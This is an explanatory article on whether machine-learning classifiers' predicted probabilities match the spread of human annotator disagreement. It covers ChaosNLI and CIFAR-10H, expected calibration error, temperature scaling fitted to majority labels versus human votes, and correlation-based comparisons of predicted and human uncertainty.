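# Does a model's predicted uncertainty match the spread of human opinion, or only its own confidence?

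## What can a model's probabilities mean when people disagree?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, to one of several categories. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and for each new input it outputs a probability for every category. People often disagree about how to label the same input, and researchers interpret a classifier's probabilities in two ways. A probability of 70% for a category can mean that about 70 in 100 people would choose it, or that the classifier's answer has a 70% chance of being correct. These interpretations require different tests, and a classifier can pass one and fail the other.

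### Two sentence pairs and their votes

Much of the research uses natural language inference, a task in which annotators (the people who supply labels) read two sentences and judge whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Nie, Zhou and Bansal gathered 100 judgments for each of several thousand items and released them as ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020). *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) reprints the pair "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing," which 35 annotators labeled entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction. In another pair, the first sentence describes a man talking to his friend while running a marathon, and the second states that a man is running. All 100 annotators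 chose entailment.

The shares of annotators who give each label to an item form its human label distribution: (0.35, 0.31, 0.34) for the loom and (1, 0, 0) for the marathon. The majority label, the one with the most votes, is entailment in both cases, though for the loom it wins by a single vote. Human spread is the degree to which annotators differ on one item. One standard measure of it is entropy,

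H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k. Entropy is zero when one label has every vote, and with three labels it cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.099. The loom pair comes to 0.367 + 0.363 + 0.367 = 1.097, almost the ceiling. The marathon pair comes to 0.

Variance, the other measure, requires numbers, so labels such as "neutral" must first be converted. The usual method is to take one label at a time and count a vote as 1 if the annotator chose that label and 0 if not. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) does this, treating a task with several labels as several yes/no questions. The variance of a yes/no vote is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when people split evenly. For entailment in the loom pair it is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, and for every label in the marathon pair it is 0. Ratings are already numbers, so their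 variance can be calculated directly, and two sets of ratings with the same entropy can have different variances. If half the raters give a film one star and half give it five, the entropy is 0.693, the same as if they had split evenly between three stars and four, but the variance is 4 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

### Why people give different labels

Nie and colleagues tried to rule out carelessness as the cause of disagreement. Annotators had to pass a test of five easy items before they began. About one in ten of the later items was a check with a known, nearly unanimous answer, and anyone who scored below 75% on these checks lost access to the task. The remaining disagreement in the loom votes is probably about whether "sewing" can loosely cover work at a loom.

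*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) distinguishes errors, which come from slips of attention, from human label variation, which occurs when people do their best and still differ. They differ because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, the question is a matter of opinion, or more than one answer is right. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the competing views cannot all hold. A majority vote erases this variation, and Plank acknowledges that telling it apart from error remains an open problem.

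In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) provide the best early evidence that the differences are real. They had annotators rate inference pairs on a sliding scale and, after removing unreliable workers, kept 496 pairs with about 39 ratings each. They reasoned that if the differences were noise, each pair's ratings would form a single bell curve around one true value. For each pair, they fitted a single curve and a mixture of curves to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs' ratings did settle around one value, but in 20% of pairs the mixture included a substantial second peak, and the extra peaks generally carried over to the held-back ratings.

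Giving people more information does not reliably make them agree more. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed annotators single words, then sentences, then paragraphs, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts demand more attention, which could explain some of the increase. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five annotators judge 225 statements, first against a caption and later against the photograph the caption described. Disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85, with no clear change on average.

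Riedler and colleagues also asked annotators how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 5.39 on captions where all the annotators agreed, and still 4.67 where they split three to two. The spread of human opinion describes the group, so it can be large even when nearly everyone in the group feels fairly certain.

### The data

ChaosNLI holds 4,645 items. Of these, 3,113 come from two standard inference sets, SNLI and MNLI. Nie and colleagues chose pairs from these sets whose majority label had won only three of the original five votes, so ChaosNLI contains far more disagreement than ordinary inference data. The other 1,532 items ask which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of events.

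The main resource for images is CIFAR-10H, from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). People sorted 10,000 tiny photographs into ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck, giving 511,400 judgments in all, or about 51 per photograph. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) describes FER+ as having up to ten votes on the emotion in each picture of a face. Annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images and 28.0% of the FER+ test images.

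*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments, labeled using 27 emotion categories plus neutral. Three or five raters from a pool of 82 labeled each comment. They could choose several emotions, so each emotion is in effect a separate yes/no question. In hate-speech datasets, raters answer similar questions about whether a comment is hateful or offensive. In rating datasets, the subject of *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), raters choose a point on an ordered scale.

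### From scores to probabilities

For each input, a typical neural classifier computes one raw score per label. It then applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities form the model's predictive distribution. The model's answer is the label with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. The predicted spread is the entropy or variance of the whole distribution, computed the same way as for the human votes.

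Training pushes the model to give high probability to each example's recorded label, which is usually the majority label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 very similar comments, and 70 people in 100 would call each of them toxic. The majority label is "toxic" for all 1,000, so the model minimises its penalty by moving towards a probability of 1 for "toxic". If the set instead kept one randomly chosen annotator's label per comment, about 700 would be labelled "toxic" and 300 "not toxic", and the best output would be 0.7. Peterson and colleagues state formally that majority labels are the right training target only if people would never choose any other category.

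Models trained on majority labels still spread probability across labels. Some of that spread arises because similar-looking items have different majority labels, and some because the model can't fit its data perfectly. Neither kind necessarily occurs on the items people disagree about.

A 50/50 output is hard to interpret when people disagree. A model may give a comment a 0.5 probability of being toxic because it has learned from many similar comments that readers split evenly over them. It may also do so because the comment uses slang missing from its training data, even if everyone who speaks that slang would agree on the answer. An expert could settle the second case, but in the first the expert's answer would be just one more opinion.

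### Two readings of the same numbers

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, gave the two readings the names and conditions that this field now needs. The first is uncertainty about model error. Write ŷ(X) for the model's answer to an input X, c(X) for its confidence in that answer, and Y for the label that counts as correct. The condition is

Pr(Y = ŷ(X) | c(X) = q) = q, for every q between 0 and 1.

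A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In one form of calibration, the frequency is how often the model is right, so if it gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, 90 of them should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

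The second reading is uncertainty about human labels. Here the condition applies to each input x separately:

Pr(Y = k | X = x) = f(k; x), for every label k,

where f(k; x) is the probability that the model gives to label k, and Y is now the label that a person drawn from the population would choose. For the loom pair the model should output 0.35, 0.31 and 0.34. Checking the error condition takes many inputs with one reference label each. Checking the human-label condition takes many people's labels for the same input, and it covers every label, including those the model ranks last.

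Ordinary explanations of calibration don't separate a model's confidence in its answer from the spread of human opinion. Baan and colleagues cite Desai and Durrett's description, in which an event with a stated probability of 70% "should occur 70% of the time". The event could be that the model's answer is correct, or that an annotator picks the label.

Baan and colleagues hold that human disagreement and the model's confidence both matter, but that using one distribution to represent both is a mistake. They reason that standard training selects the single set of parameters that makes the observed labels most probable, so the result doesn't represent doubt about whether its mapping from inputs to probabilities is right. A distribution over labels for a given input could, however, describe how people vote, provided the training data record the votes. Baan and colleagues would therefore reserve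 the predictive distribution for human variation and signal likely errors by other means, such as a separate module that learns to predict the model's mistakes.

They also concede that testing a model for a property can be useful even if nobody designed the model to have it. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models, for instance, look for grammatical information that no one trained the models to store. The argument about training therefore doesn't rule out that an ordinary classifier's predicted spread follows the spread of human opinion to some degree. Only a comparison with real votes can show how closely.

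The human-label reading assumes a single population with one distribution of labels per item, a weakness that Baan and colleagues acknowledge. If two communities each agree among themselves but differ from each other, the pooled distribution describes neither community.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A similar, older distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from randomness in the outcome, which no further information would remove, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that comes from ignorance, which information can reduce. The paper's example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin toss, and its example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili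 would give each meaning a probability of one half, as with the coin, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

A single probability cannot show whether it reflects a known chance or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a coin with an unknown chance α of landing heads. One observer knows that α is exactly 1/2. Another knows nothing and treats every value of α from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each forecasts the next toss by averaging α over what they believe, and both get 1/2. Methods that try to tell the two situations apart need something beyond a single predictive distribution, such as the separate answers of several models.

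Baan and colleagues pair the model-error reading with epistemic uncertainty and the human-label reading with aleatoric uncertainty. This pairing is a helpful first guide, but it is only approximate. Someone who knew the loom votes exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about how annotators divide, but would still guess a randomly chosen annotator's label wrong at least 65 times in 100. When "correct" means agreeing with such an annotator, the chance of error includes both kinds of uncertainty.

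The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the model is given one feature of each item but separate cleanly when a second is added, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. Similarly, if people's verdicts on a comment depend on their dialect, their disagreement is aleatoric for a model given only the comment, but partly predictable for a model also given the annotator's identity. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that, in general, what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as known.

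Annotators' votes also contain measurement error. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, but assigns each annotator's reliability and confidence to measurement uncertainty. The spread of real votes reflects both kinds of uncertainty, so a model that matched it perfectly would also reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes.

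## Why can a well-calibrated model still misstate human disagreement?

Researchers usually judge a classifier's probabilities by expected calibration error (ECE), which compares confidence with accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so ECE doesn't account for how the votes on an item were split. A classifier can therefore have a very low ECE even when its probabilities are far from the shares of people who chose each label.

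### How ECE works

To calculate ECE, researchers run the classifier on a test set and sort its N predictions into M groups by confidence, often 15 ranges of equal width. For each group Bₘ they take the average confidence, conf(Bₘ), and the share of answers that match the majority label, acc(Bₘ). ECE is the average difference between the two, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

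Here is the calculation for 200 invented predictions in three groups.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.090. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every group, so this classifier is overconfident.

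ECE compares averages, so it reveals little about any one item. A classifier that gets 75% of items right and has a confidence of 0.75 in every answer has an ECE of zero, yet it would be equally confident on the unanimous marathon pair and the evenly split loom pair.

### The oracle argument

In 2022, Baan and colleagues used a thought experiment to show a more basic problem. They imagined an "oracle" classifier that outputs the exact human label distribution for every item. No classifier could describe the votes better. Its top label is always the majority label, which makes its accuracy 1 in every group, but its confidence is below 1 whenever anyone dissents. The gap in each group is 1 minus the average confidence, so over the whole test set

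ECE(oracle) = 1 − average share of votes for the majority label.

The more people disagree, the worse the oracle scores. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to give every majority label a probability of 1, including the label that led by a single vote in the loom pair.

Baan and colleagues then ran the comparison on the roughly 1,500 SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, which means that the majority label won 75% of the votes on the average pair. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on ordinary SNLI labels, picked the majority label on only 74% of the pairs, but its ECE was 0.14. By this measure, RoBERTa was better calibrated than the oracle, which reproduces the human votes exactly.

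Trained models show the same conflict. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained one copy of a network on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on its full vote shares, then tested both on 467 other pairs. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.769 and 0.778. The copy trained on majority labels had a much better ECE, 0.036 against 0.098, but its probabilities were further from the human votes, with an average divergence of 0.226 against 0.136, where zero is a perfect match.

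### Temperature scaling

When a classifier has a high ECE, the standard remedy is temperature scaling, which adjusts its probabilities without retraining it. The classifier first computes its raw scores z for a set of held-out items. A fitting program then divides all the scores by one number T, the temperature, applies softmax, and searches for the T that gives the lowest average penalty on those items:

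L(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln softmax(zᵢ / T) at label yᵢ*,

where yᵢ* is the majority label of item i. From then on, the classifier divides its scores by that T for every new input.

A temperature (T) above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5.

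Changing the temperature doesn't change the order in which the classifier ranks the labels. If people split 20/50/30 over this item, no temperature can make the classifier's probabilities match, because its top label is the one people chose least. With only two labels, the ranking of items by the classifier's confidence also stays fixed. With three or more labels, that ranking can change, but in practice items seldom move far. Kohli found that temperature scaling raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy across items only from 0.487 to 0.491.

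When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its mean distance from the human label distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. This distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between labels to make the two distributions equal, so the scaled classifier still misplaced 22% of its probability on average. It ranked all three labels in the same order as the annotators on 62% of pairs both before and after scaling, because temperature scaling doesn't change the order in which a model ranks labels.

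These figures overstate how well temperature scaling would normally work. To see the best it could do, Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, that gave the lowest ECE on the test pairs themselves. Scaling removed many of the worst mismatches, but it also worsened predictions that had been almost exactly right. Before scaling, RoBERTa's entropy was on average 0.26 below the annotators', and afterwards it was 0.12 above. The scaled classifier also gave noticeable probability to third-choice labels that people hardly ever picked.

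As a benchmark for a good result, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each pair and used the vote shares in that sample as predictions. RoBERTa's largest errors were far larger than the sample's, with or without scaling. The comparison slightly favors the sample because its 20 votes were among the 100 used to score it, but that overlap cannot explain so large a difference.

### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

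In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the labels used to set the temperature. For example, people might split 70/30 between two labels for an item, while a classifier gives the majority label a probability of 0.9. The table shows the penalty at several temperatures, first with the majority label alone as the target and then with the 70/30 split.

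| Temperature | Probability of majority label | Penalty, majority label as target | Penalty, 70/30 split as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 1.331 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 2.59 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 0.608 | 0.497 | 0.629 |

The penalty is lowest at T = 2.59 when the target is the split, because the classifier's probability then equals the human share, but when the target is the majority label, the penalty keeps falling as T approaches zero. Items that the classifier gets wrong raise the fitted temperature, since a confident wrong answer carries a heavy penalty, and the temperature settles where the two effects balance. That balance depends on how often the classifier misses the majority label, not on how many people voted for the other labels.

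Tao and colleagues give the direction of the bias in their first proposition. Suppose a group of items has the same majority label, and that label's share of the human votes is q, which is below 1. If a classifier already gives the label a probability above q on every item, the temperature fitted to majority labels is lower than the one fitted to the votes. For the image classifier ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the temperature was 2.03 when fitted to majority labels and 3.18 when fitted to the votes. Both flatten the probabilities, but the one fitted to majority labels does not flatten them enough.

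A second proposition is that the gap between the classifier's confidence and the majority label's share of human labels cannot shrink, on average, as human entropy rises. It assumes that this share falls as human entropy rises and that confidence is roughly independent of human entropy. The result depends mainly on the second assumption, which rules out a classifier whose confidence drops on the items that divide people. Such a drop would make the gap grow more slowly, not faster as Tao and colleagues remark in an appendix. If the human share falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while confidence stays at 0.95, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.35. If confidence instead falls to 0.7, the gap grows only to 0.10.

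Their measurements still support the conclusion for the classifiers they tested. In all three dataset-classifier pairs they plotted, the gap after temperature scaling rose steadily with human entropy. On ChaosNLI, the gap ranged from 19 to 25 percentage points.

Tao and colleagues measure calibration error against individual people's labels instead of the majority label. They draw one label at random from each item's human label distribution, treat the drawn labels as correct and calculate ECE. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. This sampled-label ECE tests whether a confidence of 0.8 means that 80% of people, on average, would give the classifier's answer.

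In an artificial example, the two kinds of ECE move in opposite directions. The data are points on a plane in three clusters, each with its own majority label. People agree completely about the two outer clusters and split 70/30 over the middle one. Tao and colleagues trained a small network on the majority labels and then fitted a temperature to them. The fitted temperature, 0.62, sharpened the probabilities. Majority-label ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while sampled-label ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The latter is close to the 10% expected from a classifier that is certain of the majority label everywhere, if the clusters are equal in size, because its predictions would fail to match 30% of the sampled labels in the middle cluster. Two other standard recalibration methods, also fitted to majority labels, gave sampled-label ECEs of 9.65% and 9.70%.

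### Fitting the correction to the votes

The simplest fix keeps the single temperature but computes the penalty against the human label distribution instead of the majority label. Tao and colleagues also tested three less obvious fixes.

Single-annotation sampling needs only one label per item, as long as it comes from a randomly chosen annotator. Any one label may be unrepresentative, but the same temperature minimizes both the average penalty over random labels and the penalty over full distributions. Thousands of items are plenty for estimating the temperature, which is a single number. In all eight combinations of dataset and classifier, this method came within 0.6 percentage points of fitting the temperature to every vote.

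Label-smoothed scaling is for datasets that keep only each item's majority label. It measures how far the classifier's probability for the majority label falls short of 1 on average, then takes that amount from each item's majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels, including the majority one. If the average shortfall is 0.2 and there are three labels, the target becomes 0.867 for the majority label and 0.067 for each of the others. Fitting to these softened targets gives a higher temperature than ordinary temperature scaling does. The method uses the classifier's uncertainty as an estimate of human disagreement, so it works only to the extent that the two are similar in size.

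Dirichlet-Soft replaces the single temperature with a grid of weights that mixes the scores of all the labels, plus an offset for each label. This requires fitting 12 numbers for three labels and 110 for ten. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the ranking of the labels.

The table gives sampled-label ECE, in percent, on the two datasets with real human votes. Lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 |
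|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Dirichlet grid, majority labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature, all votes | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Temperature, one random vote per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Temperature, smoothed majority labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |
| Dirichlet-Soft, all votes | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |

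The Dirichlet grid does slightly worse than a single temperature when both use majority labels, and better than almost everything else when it uses the votes. Whether the target is majority labels or votes matters far more here than how flexible the correction is.

Tao and colleagues report that Dirichlet-Soft cuts sampled-label ECE by 55% to 87% relative to ordinary temperature scaling, and that label-smoothed scaling cuts it by 9% to 77%. These ranges include two sets of skin images that have no real votes. Instead, a program simulated nine dermatologists for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST, using rates at which doctors confuse one diagnosis with another. The distribution of simulated votes depends only on the agreed diagnosis, so it is the same for a textbook melanoma and a borderline one. On the datasets with real votes, the reductions are 71% to 84% for Dirichlet-Soft and 47% to 77%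 for label-smoothed scaling. The 9% reduction comes from ISIC 2019, where one classifier's uncertainty was a poor guide to the simulated disagreement and led to a temperature of 3.98, while the best temperature for the simulated votes was 2.68.

### How large the mismatch is in other studies

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested nine configurations (three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, and three language models on each of ChaosNLI's two inference sets). For each, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to human votes on half of the items. Dogah then scored both on the other half by the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. In all nine cases, the temperature fitted to votes was higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48, and scored better. The difference in score ranged from 0.002 to 0.134,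 and averaged 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language.

Some advantage was to be expected, since the second temperature was chosen to minimise the same score that Dogah used. The size of the advantage is more informative, but for language it probably overstates the effect of fitting to votes instead of majority labels. The first temperature came from a separate validation set, and ChaosNLI consists of unusually contested pairs. In five of the six language configurations, the temperature fitted to votes also gave a lower ECE against the majority labels. The first temperature was therefore a poor fit to these pairs even when measured against majority labels, and some of the difference reflects harder items.

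Dogah also asked whether the mismatch grows with model size. On the SNLI pairs, it rose from 0.045 for the smallest model to 0.053 for the largest, but accuracy on majority labels fell from 75% to 53%, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of accuracy. On the MNLI pairs, the mismatch shrank as model size increased. Dogah treats that result as inconclusive because accuracy was only 50% to 53%, and the same caution seems right for the SNLI trend.

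Ordinary temperature scaling can still bring a model's predictions much closer to the spread of human opinion. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each rated for severity by five annotators. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. A classifier trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 against the vote shares, and a temperature fitted to majority labels lowered it to 0.182. Even a perfect model would score about 0.069, because five votes are a small sample of opinion, so the temperature closed half of the closable gap. The classifier had been so overconfident that any reasonable flattening of its predictions brought them closer to the annotators' votes. A 12-number grid fitted to the votes reached 0.144, and the same grid fitted to a single vote per comment reached 0.146, consistent with Tao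 and colleagues' finding that one random label per item is enough.

In Inoshita and Ueno (2026), *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, better calibration came with a worse match to human raters. The main model was trained on Reddit comments from GoEmotions to predict the raters' vote shares over 28 categories, and it averages 30 versions of its final layer, sampled randomly during training. Temperature scaling lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.193 to 0.079, but its divergence from the raters rose from 0.490 to 0.528, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

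This adjustment divides the scores by 2.015, which flattens the probabilities, although Inoshita and Ueno describe it as cooling. The model's high initial ECE is better explained by its mistakes, since it chose the wrong majority label on about 61% of the test comments. A high temperature compensates for those mistakes by lowering confidence everywhere. Inoshita and Ueno instead attribute the ECE to the model's faithfulness to the raters, but that would have spread probability away from the top label, leaving the model underconfident and in need of sharpening. Each comment had only three to five raters, whose votes cover few of the 28 categories, so flattening the probabilities can easily move them away from the votes.

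Three simpler models in the same study needed sharpening, with temperatures of about 0.7, and this brought all three closer to the raters. They ended at 0.470 to 0.482, better than the main model either before or after scaling.

These results are consistent with the bias that Tao and colleagues describe, once we account for accuracy. Their argument applies to items on which the classifier ranks the majority label first, as ResNet-50 did for 97% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Because it made few mistakes, its fitted temperature was too low to match the votes. The main GoEmotions model made many mistakes, and the temperature fitted to correct for them was too high. A temperature fitted to majority labels mostly measures the classifier's own errors, so whether it also improves the match with people depends on how large those errors are relative to human disagreement.

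### Correct on average, wrong on each item

Fitting to the votes removes the bias in the target, but sampled-label ECE still averages over groups of items. Suppose people are unanimous on half the items and split 60/40 on the rest, and a classifier always picks the majority label with a confidence of 0.8. On average, its answers match 80% of the human votes, so its sampled-label ECE is zero apart from sampling noise. But its confidence is off by 20 points on every item, and its probabilities don't distinguish the contested items from the unanimous ones.

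Isotonic regression, one of the methods Tao and colleagues tested, comes close to this. It learns a rising step function that turns the classifier's confidence into the average human share for its answer. On ChaosNLI with RoBERTa-Large, it reduced sampled-label ECE from 10.55% to 2.65%, almost as low as Dirichlet-Soft. But its Brier score, which covers every label of every item, rose from 0.537 to 0.549, so its full distributions were slightly worse than those from ordinary temperature scaling.

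Bisharat and colleagues tested whether a classifier's entropy could identify contested comments. In a pair of one contested and one clear comment, the contested one had the higher entropy 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even in a model trained on the vote shares themselves, entropy still distinguished the two only at chance level after the grid was fitted to the votes. This correction brought that model's probabilities somewhat closer to the votes overall, lowering its Brier score from 0.155 to 0.137, but added almost no information about which comments people would disagree on.

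### Where ECE is the right measure

ECE is still a valid measure of whether confidence matches correctness when a question has a factual answer, such as whether a photograph shows a truck or a mole is cancerous. A doctor who sees a confidence of 0.9 needs to know whether such answers are right nine times in ten more than how many colleagues would have guessed the same. ECE measured against biopsy results can test this even where colleagues disagree, because their disagreement doesn't change the results.

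A rule can also make the majority's answer the correct one. If a website removes a comment whenever most of a panel votes to remove it, the relevant probability is that most of the panel will vote for removal. The oracle would estimate this kind of probability poorly. It gives "entailment" 0.35 for the loom pair, although entailment certainly won that vote. Its ECE is high, correctly, because its outputs are not the probability of matching the majority.

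Tao and colleagues argue that the conflict seldom matters in practice, because majority-label ECE is most useful where people agree, and there it nearly equals sampled-label ECE. When a low majority-label ECE is required, they suggest correcting towards the votes first and then applying ordinary temperature scaling. But if the first correction is itself a temperature, the second step cancels it exactly. Dividing the logits by 3.18 and then fitting a new temperature to majority labels on the same items brings the total temperature back to 2.03. Reporting both the chance of being correct and the spread of opinion therefore takes two separate numbers.

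Even when a true answer exists, ECE needs labels that record it correctly. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) analyses yes/no tasks in which labels from fallible annotators replace the true answers. It assumes that, for a given true answer, the annotators' error rates don't depend on the classifier's score. For example, an annotator might flag 80% of real cases of a disease and wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients. If a classifier gives a group of scans a 0.9 probability of disease, and 90% of them do show it, the annotator will flag 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of the scans. The perfectly calibrated classifier will therefore appear overconfident by 17 points, and testing it on more scans won't reduce that gap. A majority vote of three such annotators, if their mistakes are independent, flags 81% of the scans and reduces the apparent error to 9 points.

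## Which measures compare predicted spread with human spread?

A model's uncertainty can match human disagreement in several ways. The model can be least certain about the items people dispute most, its predicted spread can be as large as the human spread, or it can assign each label a probability equal to its share of human votes. Expected calibration error (ECE) tests none of these. Other measures do, but a model can score well on one and very poorly on another.

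### Four comments

In one dataset from *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, people rate comments as not offensive (0), maybe offensive (1) or offensive (2). The table uses this scale for four comments, with invented numbers for the share of people who chose each rating and for the model's predictions, both in the order 0, 1, 2.

| Comment | Human shares | Predicted shares | Human variance | Predicted variance | Human entropy | Predicted entropy |
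|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Joke | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.288 | 0.898 | 0.613 |
| Insult | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Satire | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The model's prediction matches the human votes exactly for the greeting but is too confident for the joke. Most people find the insult offensive, but the model predicts that most will find it harmless. For the satire, people split evenly between the two extremes, while the model predicts an even split between "not offensive" and "maybe". Real votes can also split between the extremes. In the offensive-language data, six people rated a tweet about Donald Trump and April Fools' Day, and three chose 0 while three chose 2.

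### Ordering the items

Variance correlation measures whether predicted variance is higher on the items where human variance is higher. With vᵢ for the human variance of item i, v̂ᵢ for the predicted variance, and a bar for the average over items, it is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)(v̂ᵢ − v̂̄) / √[Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² · Σᵢ (v̂ᵢ − v̂̄)²].

The correlation between a model's predicted uncertainty and the variance of human votes runs from −1 to 1. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) used it to compare several ways of estimating uncertainty about hate speech and emotion labels. Its hate-speech posts had 3.13 votes on average. Three yes/no votes have a variance of 0 if they agree and 0.222 if they don't, so for most of these posts the correlation could only reflect whether the model was more uncertain when votes were split than when they were unanimous.

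Entropy correlation replaces the variances with entropies. For the four comments, the variance correlation is 0.32 and the entropy correlation is 0.85. The satirical comment accounts for most of the difference, because its human and predicted entropies are equal but its human variance is four times the predicted variance. For ordered ratings, a model can therefore have a high entropy correlation and still predict poorly how far apart people's ratings are.

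Many researchers prefer Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the entropies of human and model distributions over 28 emotion labels. Riedler and colleagues correlate human uncertainty with predictive entropy and with the number of labels in a model's "prediction set", the labels that the model can't confidently rule out. With three possible labels, that number can only be 1, 2 or 3, so many items are tied. The choice between Pearson and Spearman often makes little difference. For Kohli's model trained on majority labels, the entropy correlation was 0.487 with Pearson and 0.466 with Spearman.

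Correlations do not measure whether the predicted spread is as large as the human spread. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* illustrates this with two yes/no items. The human shares of "yes" are 0.4 and 0.5, which give variances of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The predicted shares are 0.1 and 0.2, which give variances of 0.09 and 0.16. The correlation between the human and predicted variances is 1, although the model understates the variance of both items.

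The arithmetic is right, but the example proves less than it seems to, because with two items any correlation is either 1 or −1 (or undefined, if the two human variances or the two model variances are equal). An example with three items avoids this problem. Suppose the shares of people who say "yes" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which gives variances of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25. A model that predicts shares of about 0.037, 0.069 and 0.113 has variances of 0.036, 0.064 and 0.100. These are exactly 40% of the human values, so the correlation is again 1, even though the model expects only 11% of people to say "yes" on the item that divides them evenly.

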